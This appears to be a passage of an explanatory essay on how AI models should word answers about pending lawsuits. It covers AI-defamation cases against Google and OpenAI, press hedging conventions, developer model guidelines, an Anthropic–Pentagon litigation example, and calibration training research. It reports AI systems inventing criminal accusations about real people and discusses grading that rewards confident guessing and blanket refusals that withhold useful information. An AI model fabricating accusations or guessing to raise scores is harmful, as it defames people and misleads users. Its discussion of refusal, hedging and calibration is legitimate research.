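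The Munich court's findings of fact are provisional. The publishers supplied a sworn statement that they had no connection with the other companies, and Google offered no specific evidence against it, so the court treated the connection as untrue for these proceedings. The court refused to ban a claim that the publishers worked with a particular debt collector. It considered that claim less damaging, and the publishers hadn't shown it was false. The court also did not decide whether Google must check an overview before anyone complains, because the publishers had complained on 2 February 2026. According to the court, a search eight days later still returned a similar text.

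*German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports that the ruling was not final on 12 June 2026 and that Google said it would appeal. It also dates the ruling to 12 June, but the judgment is dated 28 May, so a model that relied on the news story would give a date about two weeks too late. Other German courts may disagree with the Munich court. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), an article by the German law firm Grünecker, describes the question as an emerging debate.

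### Wolf River Electric v. Google

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, sued Google in a state court on 11 March 2025. According to its complaint, as reported by PPC Land, a marketing news site, AI Overviews displayed the claim that Minnesota's attorney general was suing the company over deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had sued other solar companies and lenders in 2022. Wolf River alleges that none of the four sources cited in one overview mentioned it. If so, the error came from retrieval merging separate parties. The details varied with the search, with one version dating the lawsuit to 2022 and another to March 2024. Customers told the company they had read that it had settled.

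Wolf River alleges that its customers, unlike Riehl, believed the overviews and cancelled contracts. It says one customer ended a $150,000 order and a nonprofit dropped projects worth about $174,000. The cancelled contracts it lists total about $388,000. The company also says it lost around $25 million in sales in 2024, and it claims $110 million to $210 million in damages. No court has yet tested any of these numbers. The listed contracts are less than half a percent of even the lower damages figure, so most of the claim depends on losses that will be harder to prove.

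Some of the overviews carried the warning "Generative AI is experimental. For legal advice, consult a professional," but users saw it only if they clicked "Show more". Wolf River argues that the warning doesn't indicate that the statement might be false. Google has acknowledged that mistakes can happen with new technology and says it acted quickly to fix the problem, but PPC Land reports that a search on 11 November 2025 still produced the claim about a lawsuit.

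Google moved the case to federal court in June 2025. On 9 January 2026 the federal court sent it back to the state court in Ramsey County because Google had moved it too late. Wolf River won that ruling, but it decided only which court should hear the case, so a model that wrote "a judge ruled against Google over its false AI Overview" would be making a stage error. As of 15 November 2026, yam News had found no report of a state court ruling on whether Google defamed Wolf River, and listed the suit as pending.

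### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in Delaware on 22 October 2025. He lists 22 statements that he says Google's AI tools made about him between August and October 2025. Several describe invented legal disputes, including criminal charges, a guilty plea and convictions. Google has not argued that any of the statements are true.

On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams (2026) denied Google's motion to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*. A plaintiff in Delaware needs only a conceivable chance of winning to survive such a motion. Starbuck alleges, for example, that Google's AI generated an admission that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was asking the court to trust an AI he accuses of constantly making things up. The judge replied that the admission was at least possibly accurate, which was enough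 at this stage.

Google also argued that its disclaimers meant no reasonable person could have relied on the statements. Judge Adams did not decide whether that was right. Starbuck's complaint didn't mention a disclaimer and Google didn't attach one to its motion, so she couldn't tell what wording users had seen when they asked about Starbuck, or how prominent it was. She distinguished Walters partly because Judge Cason had ruled after discovery, with evidence of the warnings Riehl received. Delaware law also doesn't require proof that a reader believed the statement, so it would have mattered less there that Riehl didn't believe ChatGPT.

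The two plaintiffs' allegations about fault also differ. Starbuck says he complained to Google publicly in 2023 and 2024, and that its legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements. He also alleges that Google deliberately built its AI to defame him, again citing a supposed admission by the AI. The judge noted that Google had cited no case on whether a disclaimer protects a company accused of deliberate falsehood. Discovery may show that the letters never mentioned these statements, or that the admission was itself invented.

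The ruling leaves nearly everything else undecided too, including who saw the statements and whether anyone at Google acted with actual malice. Google accepted, for the purposes of the motion only, that an AI's output can be defamatory, so the judge didn't rule on that either. Walters's suit against OpenAI shows why it would be a mistake to read much into the denial. The Superior Court of Gwinnett County's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* let that suit go ahead in January 2024, but OpenAI won sixteen months later.

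A model could easily misread even the court's opinion. Judge Adams explains near the start that she won't always use words like "alleged" and that she isn't endorsing Starbuck's account. Later paragraphs present his allegations as plain statements. A model that retrieved only one of those paragraphs could report an allegation as a finding.

News coverage and legal memos about a lawsuit can be inaccurate or out of date. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that the ruling could make Google liable for statements by Bard, its earlier chatbot. According to the opinion, Starbuck isn't suing over those statements and uses them only as evidence of what Google knew. Quinn Emanuel's memo still describes Google's motion as pending, although the judge denied it in July. The suit was still pending as of 15 November 2026, according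 to yam News.

### A dated hedge compared with a standing disclaimer

Riehl received a standing disclaimer and specific warnings, and he had his own reasons for doubt. Judge Cason relied on all three together, so her ruling doesn't show how much any one would have counted alone. Quinn Emanuel nevertheless advises developers to build systems that warn users when a model lacks the information they asked for.

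The reasoning in the other cases partly supports that advice. The Munich judges objected that nothing in the overview itself suggested it might be unreliable. A hasty reader is more likely to see "as of November 2025" in the sentence about a lawsuit than a notice behind a button. A specific hedge also doesn't undermine the whole product, because it tells the reader which part of the answer to check. It is easier to prove as well, because it is part of the text the plaintiff complains about, whereas Google couldn't yet show which disclaimer people had seen alongside the statements about Starbuck.

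Hedging does not excuse an accusation that was never true. One of the Munich overviews stated only that there were "indications" of scams, and the other used the word "alleged" in a heading. The court banned the claims anyway, including the claim that there were indications. In A v. B, nobody has ever charged B with fraud, so "As of June 2026, B was facing fraud charges" is as false as the same sentence without a date. Adding a date helps only if the information was correct on that date, because the sentence then stays true and the developer needs no disclaimer to excuse it.

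The plaintiffs in all four cases complained of accusations that had never been true, so none of the cases involved a statement that was once accurate but had become outdated. Suppose instead that prosecutors had charged B, a jury had acquitted it in September 2026, and a model still wrote in December that B "is facing fraud charges". Judge Cason's use of the cutoff warning suggests that such a warning might help the developer, at least if the reader was as well informed as Riehl. A general warning would be less useful to a reader who didn't know about the acquittal, because it wouldn't identify this particular statement as out of date.

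Courts also haven't decided whether a developer could be negligent for leaving out dates. Walters lost on negligence partly because he offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would do. If some developers made dated wording routine, a future plaintiff could cite their practice as evidence of ordinary care. Wolf River's suit may be the first to test such an argument, because a private company generally has to prove only negligence. But the suit may settle first. Nina Brown, a professor of media law quoted by PPC Land, expects AI companies to settle the cases they are likely to lose.

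## How should the answer be worded?

Newspapers and encyclopedias have long had rules for describing undecided cases, and most of those rules suit language models too. The main gap is that the rules assume readers can see the date of the text or that somebody will update it.

### Rules for reporters and Wikipedia editors

The *AP Stylebook*, which many American newsrooms use, advises reporters to name the source of an allegation, such as an indictment or a police statement. It recommends "accused of the slaying" over "accused slayer", which calls the person a slayer, and "arrested on a charge of" over "arrested for", which suggests that the person did it. The Society of Professional Journalists, in its code of ethics, asks reporters to give people accused of wrongdoing a chance to respond.

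Similarly, under Wikipedia's policy on biographies of living persons, editors should include any denial the person has made and presume anyone accused of a crime innocent until a court convicts them. If the person is not a public figure, editors must seriously consider leaving the accusation out unless there is a conviction. Under the German Press Council's code, a newspaper that has reported a conviction still open to appeal should also report a later acquittal.

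In the United States, the presumption of innocence ends with a conviction, but in France it lasts until no ordinary appeal remains. Marine Le Pen's conviction was still before France's highest criminal court on 17 October 2026, so an answer that mentions it should mention the appeal in the same sentence.

The word "alleged" is useful only for something in dispute. Wikipedia's style manual accepts it for wrongdoing that no court has ruled on, but warns that elsewhere it can imply that a claim is false. If A and B agree that they signed a contract, calling it "the alleged contract" would mislead readers.

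### What changes for a model with a cutoff

When a chatbot writes "the suit is pending," the sentence seems to describe today, so the model has to include the date of its information. A reader who finds the same sentence in a newspaper from March knows that it describes March. Wikipedia is a closer comparison, because its readers also expect current information. Its style manual discourages words like "currently" and recommends "as of" with a date.

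Unlike a reporter, a model answering from memory can't call the court clerk before it answers or issue a correction to last week's users after a jury acquits someone. It also can't ask anyone for a response, so "I know of no response from B" is accurate where "B has not responded to the claims" would be unsupported.

Wikipedia's caution about private individuals matters more for a model, which might keep repeating a charge for a year after prosecutors dropped it. If a user only asks who someone is, a model that can't search should leave out an unproven accusation against a private person. If the user asks about the charge itself, the model should give its stage and date. A model's memory is a poor background check, so an employer or landlord who wants to know about accusations would do better to consult court records.

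### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

The system prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, gives the end of June 2026 as Claude's reliable knowledge cutoff. Claude should answer as a well-informed person in June 2026 would if talking to someone from today (Anthropic, *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1*, 2026, German edition with the prompt in English). For current news, it should give its latest information, say that it may be outdated and suggest a web search. It should neither confirm nor deny claims about later events that it can't check.

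These rules are sensible, but they don't require the answer to include the date of the information. "The suit is pending, though this may be outdated" would comply, but the user couldn't tell whether the information was one month old or thirteen.

Two other instructions are hard to reconcile. Anthropic tells Claude to keep caveats brief and mention its cutoff only when relevant, but also to warn users wherever newer information could supersede what it knows. Newer information could supersede almost any statement about an ongoing case, so a model that followed the second instruction literally would hedge almost every sentence.

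The Model Spec is OpenAI's formal framework for model behavior (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). Its October 2025 version offers a more useful test of when to hedge, which is whether expressing uncertainty would, or should, affect what the user does (OpenAI, 2025). More doubt and higher stakes both call for a clearer warning. A supplier about to sign a contract with B needs to know that the suit may have ended, while a student who wants an example of a contract dispute probably doesn't.

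OpenAI also ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. In one of its examples, the bad answer gives Paraguay's "current" population from the 2022 census, which closely resembles reporting a dispute's outdated status as current. The good answer comes from a web search and starts with the date.

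The ranking covers only how confidently to make a given claim. With a lawsuit, it is often better to change the claim. Instead of saying "The suit is probably pending," which may be wrong, the model can say "As of November 2025, no court had decided whether B broke the contract," which needs no hedge. Because the dated sentence doesn't give the suit's current status, the model should add that it doesn't know what has happened since.

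Both companies also warn against too much doubt. In its constitution for Claude, a document about the character and values it wants the model to have, Anthropic asks Claude to express neither more nor less confidence than it has. OpenAI wants its models to describe significant views fairly, but to avoid false neutrality where there is no valid opposing view. Gemini's answer that it was up to each individual to decide whether Lucy Letby was innocent would break both rules.

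### Four policies

A model asked about A v. B in December 2026 could follow any of these policies.

| Policy | Possible answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Decline | "I can't comment on lawsuits that may be ongoing." | The user learns nothing, although the model knows something useful. |
| Give the last known stage and its date | "As of November 2025, no court had decided whether B broke the contract." | The user may assume that nothing has happened since. |
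| Add how likely a change is | "The suit may well have ended since then." | The estimate depends on which cases count as similar. |
| Search first | "A and B settled in September 2026." | The search may find nothing, or only old pages. |

The right choice depends partly on how much harm a false statement would do. Let p be the probability that a statement is true, B the benefit of making it if it is true, and H the harm if it is false. Stating it outright is worthwhile only if

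pB > (1 − p)H, or p > H / (H + B)

Suppose that wrongly calling a person guilty does 50 times as much harm as correctly reporting a conviction does good. The model should then report a conviction only if it is more than 98 percent sure there was one, and a 90 percent conviction rate falls well short of that. For a contract suit between two companies, wrongly saying the suit has ended might do only three times as much harm as correctly saying so does good, which gives a threshold of 75 percent. The earlier estimates put the chance that A v. B had ended at between 53 and 65 percent, so the model should not say "the suit has ended", but it could fairly say "the suit may well have ended". These weights are made up, but any plausible ones would require much more certainty for an accusation of crime than for a commercial dispute.

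Declining to answer protects the accused person but can leave the user without information they need. Someone who asks whether a doctor is facing charges may have an appointment with that doctor next week, and if the model refuses to answer, they may turn to a social media rumor that omits the stage the case has reached. OpenAI argues that refusing to discuss a polarizing subject is a form of agenda because it implicitly endorses the status quo. This argument is weaker for private disputes than for politics, but a refusal can also make an innocent person look suspicious. Giving the last known stage of the case, with its date, offers the accused most of the same protection and still informs the user.

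The policies also work well together. A model that can search should do so and give the date of the newest source it finds. If it can't search, it should give the last known stage of the dispute with its date, and mention that this may have changed if a change could affect what the user does. It should decline only where even an accurate answer would do harm, for example by naming a young victim. If it has never heard of the dispute, it only needs to say, "I don't know of such a lawsuit."

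OpenAI's guideline is to avoid percentages unless the user asks for them. That is right for most lawsuits, because the estimate depends on which cases are chosen for comparison, so "a 65 percent chance that the suit has ended" looks more exact than it is. A reason is more helpful than a number because the user can use it to assess the estimate, as in "The judge was due to rule in August, so there is probably a decision by now."

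### How readers respond to hedges

Few studies have tested how readers respond to hedged AI answers, and the best known are about medicine and general knowledge rather than law. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers included first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. This seems to be because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

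This suggests that "my information ends in June 2026" may work better than "details may have changed". But the participants saw expressions of doubt about whether an answer was correct, whereas a dated answer about a lawsuit is correct as of its date and doesn't cover later events. Readers may respond differently to these two kinds of uncertainty. Some might see "as of November 2025" and still conclude that the suit is pending.

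In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found that people relied heavily on a model's answers whether or not the answers expressed certainty. An unhedged "the suit is pending" would therefore probably persuade readers about as well as "the suit is definitely pending". Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when they didn't make it more accurate. A detailed history of the motions in A v. B might similarly make old information seem more reliable.

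Developers may worry that hedges will make users distrust the product. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, mostly on statistics such as unemployment figures. Telling people about uncertainty lowered their trust only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than as a numerical range. Giving an exact date might therefore reduce trust less than a vague warning would, but nobody seems to have tested this for court cases.

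One sentence saying that the status of the case may have changed can cover the whole answer. If the answer also warns that the filing date and the name of the court may have changed, the user can't tell which part to check.

### A real example with two courts

The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk is a good test because two courts have ruled differently on it. The following account comes mainly from *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, a case summary with a docket from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. "Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.

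The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the designation. Hegseth also barred military contractors from doing business with the company.

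The label rests on two laws, and a different court is reviewing its use under each. This partly explains why the early rulings differed, according to another article from the think tank AEI. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. The D.C. column below is based on a companion page, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

| | California case | D.C. case |
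|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| First ruling | 26 March: preliminary injunction for Anthropic | 8 April: refusal to suspend the designation during the review |
| Stage in late June 2026 | Both sides had asked for summary judgment | Argued on 19 May, with more briefs due by 3 August |
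| After June | 27 August: judgment for Anthropic | 25 September: designation upheld, 2–1; Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October |

In late June neither court had made a final ruling. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had found that Anthropic was likely to succeed on its claims of retaliation and lack of due process, but her *Preliminary Injunction Order* applied only "pending final resolution of this action or further order of this Court". The appeals court in Washington had refused emergency relief but agreed to speed up the case because Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

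The words "for now" in that headline are a good short way to describe a temporary ruling. By contrast, the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) reported that the court had refused a preliminary injunction, when Anthropic had asked for a stay, which would have suspended the designation. The practical difference is small, but a model trained on the article could wrongly learn that two courts had given opposite answers to the same request.

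The word "stay" could cause a worse mistake. The government appealed Judge Lin's injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which granted the government's motion to stay the appeal until the D.C. court ruled. A model could easily misreport this as a stay of the injunction, which would wrongly suggest that the government was winning in California.

### The answer from memory

Suppose that a user asks on 5 December 2026, "Did Anthropic win its lawsuit against the Pentagon?" The model is Claude Fable 5.1, and search is off. Here is a poor answer:

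> Yes. A federal judge ruled that the Pentagon illegally retaliated against Anthropic and struck down its designation as a supply-chain risk. An appeals court declined to step in. The case is ongoing, but my information may be outdated.

And here is a better one:

> Neither side had won as of late June 2026, when my information ends. Anthropic was challenging two designations, made under different laws, in two courts. In California, a judge temporarily blocked one of them on 26 March, finding that Anthropic was likely to prove illegal retaliation. The government said it had acted for national security reasons, and it appealed. In Washington, D.C., an appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation during its review, so that designation stayed in force. The court heard arguments on 19 May. Both courts have probably ruled since then, so you may want to search for news of each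 case and, because Anthropic made me, check an independent source.

The changes, in order:

- "Yes" becomes "Neither side had won as of late June 2026". The question assumes that there was one lawsuit and that it is over, and the better answer corrects both assumptions. If the model remembered nothing after the May argument, the date should be May, whatever its official cutoff.
- "Ruled that the Pentagon illegally retaliated" becomes "likely to prove illegal retaliation". In March Judge Lin had found only that Anthropic would probably succeed, so the poor answer makes a stage error.
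- "Struck down" becomes "temporarily blocked", because the order was to last only until a final ruling.
- The government's explanation is new. Lawfare, a site about law and national security, reports the government's position that distrust of Anthropic and fear of undisclosed limits in its products justified the designation. Judge Lin began the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* in a similar way, by setting out what each side "says".
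- "An appeals court declined to step in" suggests that the court in Washington was reviewing Judge Lin's decision. It was hearing a separate case about a different law, so the better answer keeps the two apart.
- "My information may be outdated" becomes "Both courts have probably ruled since then". The stronger wording is justified because one court had already heard arguments on a fast schedule and the other had requests for a final ruling before it.
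- The last sentence tells the user that the model's maker is a party. Newspapers often include a similar note when they report on their owners.

The poor answer's second sentence had come true by December, because Judge Lin made that ruling on 27 August. The model couldn't have known this from text that ended in June. If the judge had ruled for the government, the model would have produced the same sentence and been wrong.

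The better answer is about three times as long. If the user wants one line, "Not as of late June 2026, but both courts have probably ruled since" keeps the most important parts.

### The answer after a search

With search on, the model can report the later rulings:

> Anthropic has won in one court and lost in another, under different laws. On 27 August 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic, and canceled one of the company's two designations as a supply-chain risk. I couldn't find out whether the government has appealed. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by 2 to 1 and rejected the retaliation claim. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and that request was still pending on 20 November, the date of the newest report I found. The Pentagon could therefore still keep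 Anthropic out of military contracts under the law behind the designation that was upheld. Anthropic made me, so you may want to check an independent source.

The answer no longer includes "probably" because the model now has both rulings. The only remaining hedges are about the possible government appeal and the rehearing, and from each the user can see what to look up. The third paragraph uses the date of the newest report, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), rather than the date of the question, because the court could have acted in the two weeks between them.

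One article might not have given a model enough information to describe the dispute accurately. In August, a month before Anthropic lost in Washington, Huamani (2026) reported that a judge had ruled for the company. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) is a safer source because it covers both rulings. But a model that read only its headline would miss that Judge Lin had blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

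Case pages can also mislead. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse describes the September judgment in its summary of the D.C. case, but its docket entries stop on 26 August. A model that read only the entries would conclude that the court had not ruled. According to the summary, the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, argued that Anthropic "did" fall within the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. That would be an odd reason to dissent from a ruling against Anthropic, so the sentence is probably missing a "not". A careful model would give the 2–1 vote but leave out the reason for the dissent until it had read the opinion.

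The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that the trial court closed the California case on 27 August and that the Ninth Circuit case was still going on in October. Both can be true, because that appeal is about the March injunction. The Clearinghouse page doesn't show whether the government also appealed the August judgment. The government normally had 60 days, until 26 October, so by December it had either appealed or probably lost the chance. The answer should include a sentence such as "I don't know whether the government appealed the August judgment."

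Morse expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. But that is a small sample, and full courts rarely agree to a rehearing. If a user asks what will happen next, the model could mention the prediction and attribute it to Morse, but a short answer about who won doesn't need it.

### When the user reports a ruling the model has not seen

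Suppose search is off again and the user asks, "Now that the appeals court has upheld the blacklisting, can Anthropic still sell to the Pentagon?" The user is right about the ruling, but a model whose training data ends in June can't verify that.

If it answered, "The court hasn't ruled yet," it would be wrong, and it would be correcting a user who knew more than it did. If it answered, "Yes, the court found that...", it would have to invent the court's reasons. OpenAI warns against a related habit, in which a model changes its position only to agree with the user. Anthropic's rule to neither confirm nor deny avoids both mistakes, but on its own it could lead to an unhelpful reply. A conditional answer is better:

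> I can't confirm that ruling, because my information ends in June 2026, before the court had decided. If it did uphold the designation, the Pentagon can keep excluding Anthropic from contracts under that law. Anthropic could still ask the full court to rehear the case or go to the Supreme Court. In March a California judge temporarily blocked a separate designation under another law, and the ruling you describe wouldn't by itself restore that designation.

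This answer would have been just as good if the user had been mistaken about the ruling, because everything after "if" describes what such a ruling would mean. The model can still correct errors that don't depend on later news. If the user had asked what the jury decided, it could have answered that neither case was before a jury in June. According to Lawfare, both sides in the California case agreed that the judge could decide on the written record.

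A user's statement is still evidence. Suppose the model estimates that there was a 40 percent chance that the court had upheld the designation by December, and that users are 20 times as likely to report such a ruling if it was issued as if it wasn't. A user's report then raises the probability to about 93 percent. For a dispute between a company and a government, that is high enough to treat the ruling as a working assumption and spend most of the answer on its consequences.

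A user's statement is not enough for a model to repeat an accusation against a person as fact. Suppose a user writes that B's chief executive was convicted of fraud in October, and asks how this affects A v. B. Even if the model is 93 percent confident that the user is right, that is below the 98 percent threshold from the earlier example, and other people may see its answer without the question. It could reply, "I know of no fraud charges against B's chief executive, but my information ends in June 2026 and I can't check what has happened since." It can then answer the question without calling the chief executive a criminal, by explaining how a fraud conviction can affect a contract suit in general.

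## How could models be trained to speak this way?

A developer can put rules for describing lawsuits in the system prompt, but rules work poorly if training has rewarded the opposite habit. Most research on changing that habit is about calibrating a model's stated confidence, and a smaller body of work is about how models handle time, but good answers about pending cases depend on both.

### Why ordinary grading teaches guessing

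After a model has learned from its training text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual scoring teaches models to guess. A right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing. If there is a 30 percent chance that A and B have settled, saying that they settled earns 0.3 points on average, which is more than "I don't know" earns. This scoring also rewards guessing by a model with search when the search finds nothing useful.

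Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined use this kind of scoring. The researchers want developers to change these benchmarks, because adding another test for false statements would not stop guessing from raising scores on all the others.

Their alternative is to state a confidence target, t, in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If p is the probability that an answer is right, its average score is

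p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3), so the expected score for the 30 percent guess is 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8. The model does better by saying it doesn't know.

The penalty plays the same role as the ratio of harm to benefit in the earlier rule for when to state something outright. A 3-point penalty matches the 75 percent threshold for saying that a contract suit has ended, and a 50-point penalty matches the 98 percent threshold for reporting a conviction.

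Besides scoring, the initial training on text also causes false statements. Kalai and colleagues show that a model would make some even if that text contained no errors. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If a fifth of these facts appear only once in the text, they expect a model that has had no further training to get at least a fifth of them wrong. The outcome of an ordinary lawsuit may also appear only once, in a short news item, although it is easier to guess than a birthday.

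A developer would want one model to apply a high confidence target to crimes and a lower one to contract suits. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) explains why an earlier attempt to train a model to follow targets stated in the prompt failed. The training algorithm compared a group of answers to the same question and rescaled their scores by how much they varied. Suppose half the answers are right. With a target of 0.5, right answers score 1 and wrong ones −1. With a target of 0.9, they score 1 and −9, but rescaling turns these scores into 1 and −1 as well. This removes the heavier penalty, so training does little to make the model treat the two targets differently.

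He and colleagues removed the rescaling and gradually shrank the scores at high targets so that huge penalties wouldn't destabilize training. When they raised the target from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions a small model declined rose from about 19 to about 49 percent. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from about 68 to about 81 percent, still short of the 90 percent requested.

The method barely helped with obscure facts, which would include the outcome of a little-known lawsuit. On SimpleQA, a test of such facts, the small model's accuracy fell short of the target by an average of 38 percentage points, compared with 39 after ordinary training. A larger model apparently declined more of these questions, but the answers it gave were still mostly wrong. The researchers tested no target above 0.95, so their results don't show whether a model could follow a 98 percent threshold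 for accusations of crime.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Instead of choosing between an answer and silence, a model can say how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a confidence, q, with each answer and rewarded it by the formula

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer given with 90 percent confidence scores −0.81, and the same answer given with 10 percent confidence scores −0.01.

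If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states it with confidence q, the average reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q². This is highest when q equals p, where it is p². Because p² grows with p, the model should also give the answer most likely to be right. For example, if there is a 65 percent chance that A v. B has ended, the average reward for saying so is 0.42 with 65 percent confidence and 0.31 with 99 percent confidence.

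The squared gap matters because if the developer used the logarithm of the probability instead, another common way to score forecasts, a deliberately wrong answer could score higher than an honest one. An honest answer with a 50 percent chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed one or both of the needed paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, which resembles a search that finds the complaint but not the ruling. Calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary training. Accuracy was about the same, at 62 and 63 percent. On six unfamiliar tests, calibration error was 0.21, compared with 0.46 after ordinary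 training and 0.40 before either kind of training.

An error of 0.21 is still large, like telling users that suits are 80 percent likely to be pending when only about 59 percent are. On unfamiliar questions, the model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers also tended to add up to more than 100 percent, as if it had called A v. B 70 percent likely to be pending and 60 percent likely to have settled. But instructions alone helped much less than training. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyze its uncertainty before giving a confidence lowered its error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

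Later attempts with similar rewards have had mixed results. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a run in which a model's average confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while its accuracy varied from 0.69 to 0.81. The researchers had tuned the setup only lightly, so this shows only that the method isn't guaranteed to work.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. Reinforcement learning can reward only the outputs a model produces, and the three models they examined gave a confidence below 50 percent in fewer than 5 percent of their answers. A model that almost never gives a confidence of 20 percent has almost no chance to learn when that figure is right. After training with the reward from Damani and colleagues, one model's accuracy was 39.1 percent lower on a hard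 mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7 percent lower.

To address this, they added a training stage before reinforcement learning. For each question, they sampled 50 answers and gave each one a target confidence equal to the average of its own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the share of the 50 that were right. They then drew equally from all the target values, so that the model was trained to express low confidence as often as high. The extra stage reduced calibration error from 14 to 9 percentage points on mathematics and from 31 to 18 on other tasks.

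They also tested a version in which the model could say only "low", "medium" or "high". The extra stage lowered its error on the non-mathematical tasks from 24 to 20 points, leaving it only slightly worse than the version with percentages. This is encouraging for describing lawsuits, where "may have ended" and "has probably ended" are usually better than a percentage.

An answer about a lawsuit usually makes several claims, however, and some are more certain than others. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to train a model, Llama 2 7B, to express a suitable level of confidence in each claim. They generated many paragraphs about the same subject and had another model merge them into one, stating each claim more confidently if more of the paragraphs contained it. After training on the merged paragraphs, Llama 2 7B wrote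 sentences such as "I am uncertain whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland" about Rory Byrne, a racing car designer who was born in South Africa.

A second step rewarded the model according to how well a simulated reader could answer a related question using only the paragraph. The model is far behind current ones, but this kind of reward fits lawsuits well. A reader who sees "as of November 2025, no court had decided the case" may nonetheless conclude that the suit is still pending. If the reward depended on the accuracy of the reader's estimate, training would push the model to prevent that misunderstanding.

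### Making time part of training

These rewards don't teach a model that facts change. HotpotQA and mathematics questions have fixed answers, so a model could learn to be well calibrated on them and still say with 95 percent confidence that A v. B is pending, because it learned this from good sources when it was true.

*Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021) described putting the date in front of each piece of training text. A model trained this way recalled dated facts better, made better-calibrated predictions about future changes and took less computation to update with newer text. *Set the Clock* (2024) described tuning an already trained model, LLaMa2, on questions with answers correct for a chosen year. Tuning produced answers for 2021 or 2022 more often than simply asking for that year in the prompt did. This suggests that training can reduce parametric temporal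 conflict, the problem described earlier, by bringing out newer facts that a model has stored but doesn't give by default.

Tuning to one year has a drawback for lawsuits, since someone may ask where a case stood in August and where it stands in December. *TiMoE* (2025) avoids this by dividing a model into parts trained on text from different periods. When a question comes with a date, the model switches off the parts trained on later text. It scored about 3 percent higher on dated questions than ordinary models of similar size that were given the date in the question, which is a small gain for redesigning the whole model.

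A more common approach is continual training, in which a developer keeps training an existing model on newer or more specialized text. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) describe a large example from Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw and the Reuters news agency. They started with Qwen3.5-397B, an open Chinese model, and trained it on 200 billion tokens. About a third came from the company's own documents, such as news, court decisions and statutes, and another third from rewritten versions of them. The rest was general text meant to keep the model from losing other skills.

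That wasn't enough to prevent forgetting, so they averaged the new weights with those from before this training. Training hard and keeping only a modest share of the change worked better than training gently. After further stages, the model averaged 78.4 percent on legal tests, compared with 73.3 for the original Qwen model. Its score on general factual questions fell from 76.2 to 73.7, so more legal text didn't make it more reliable about facts in general.

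Chen and colleagues also point out that a valid document can still be the wrong answer to a question, because later events may have superseded it. Adding more documents doesn't solve that problem. Continual training can move a model's cutoff from June to October, but the training data still won't include a suit's settlement in November, so the model still needs to be able to date its claims.

### A data recipe for pending cases

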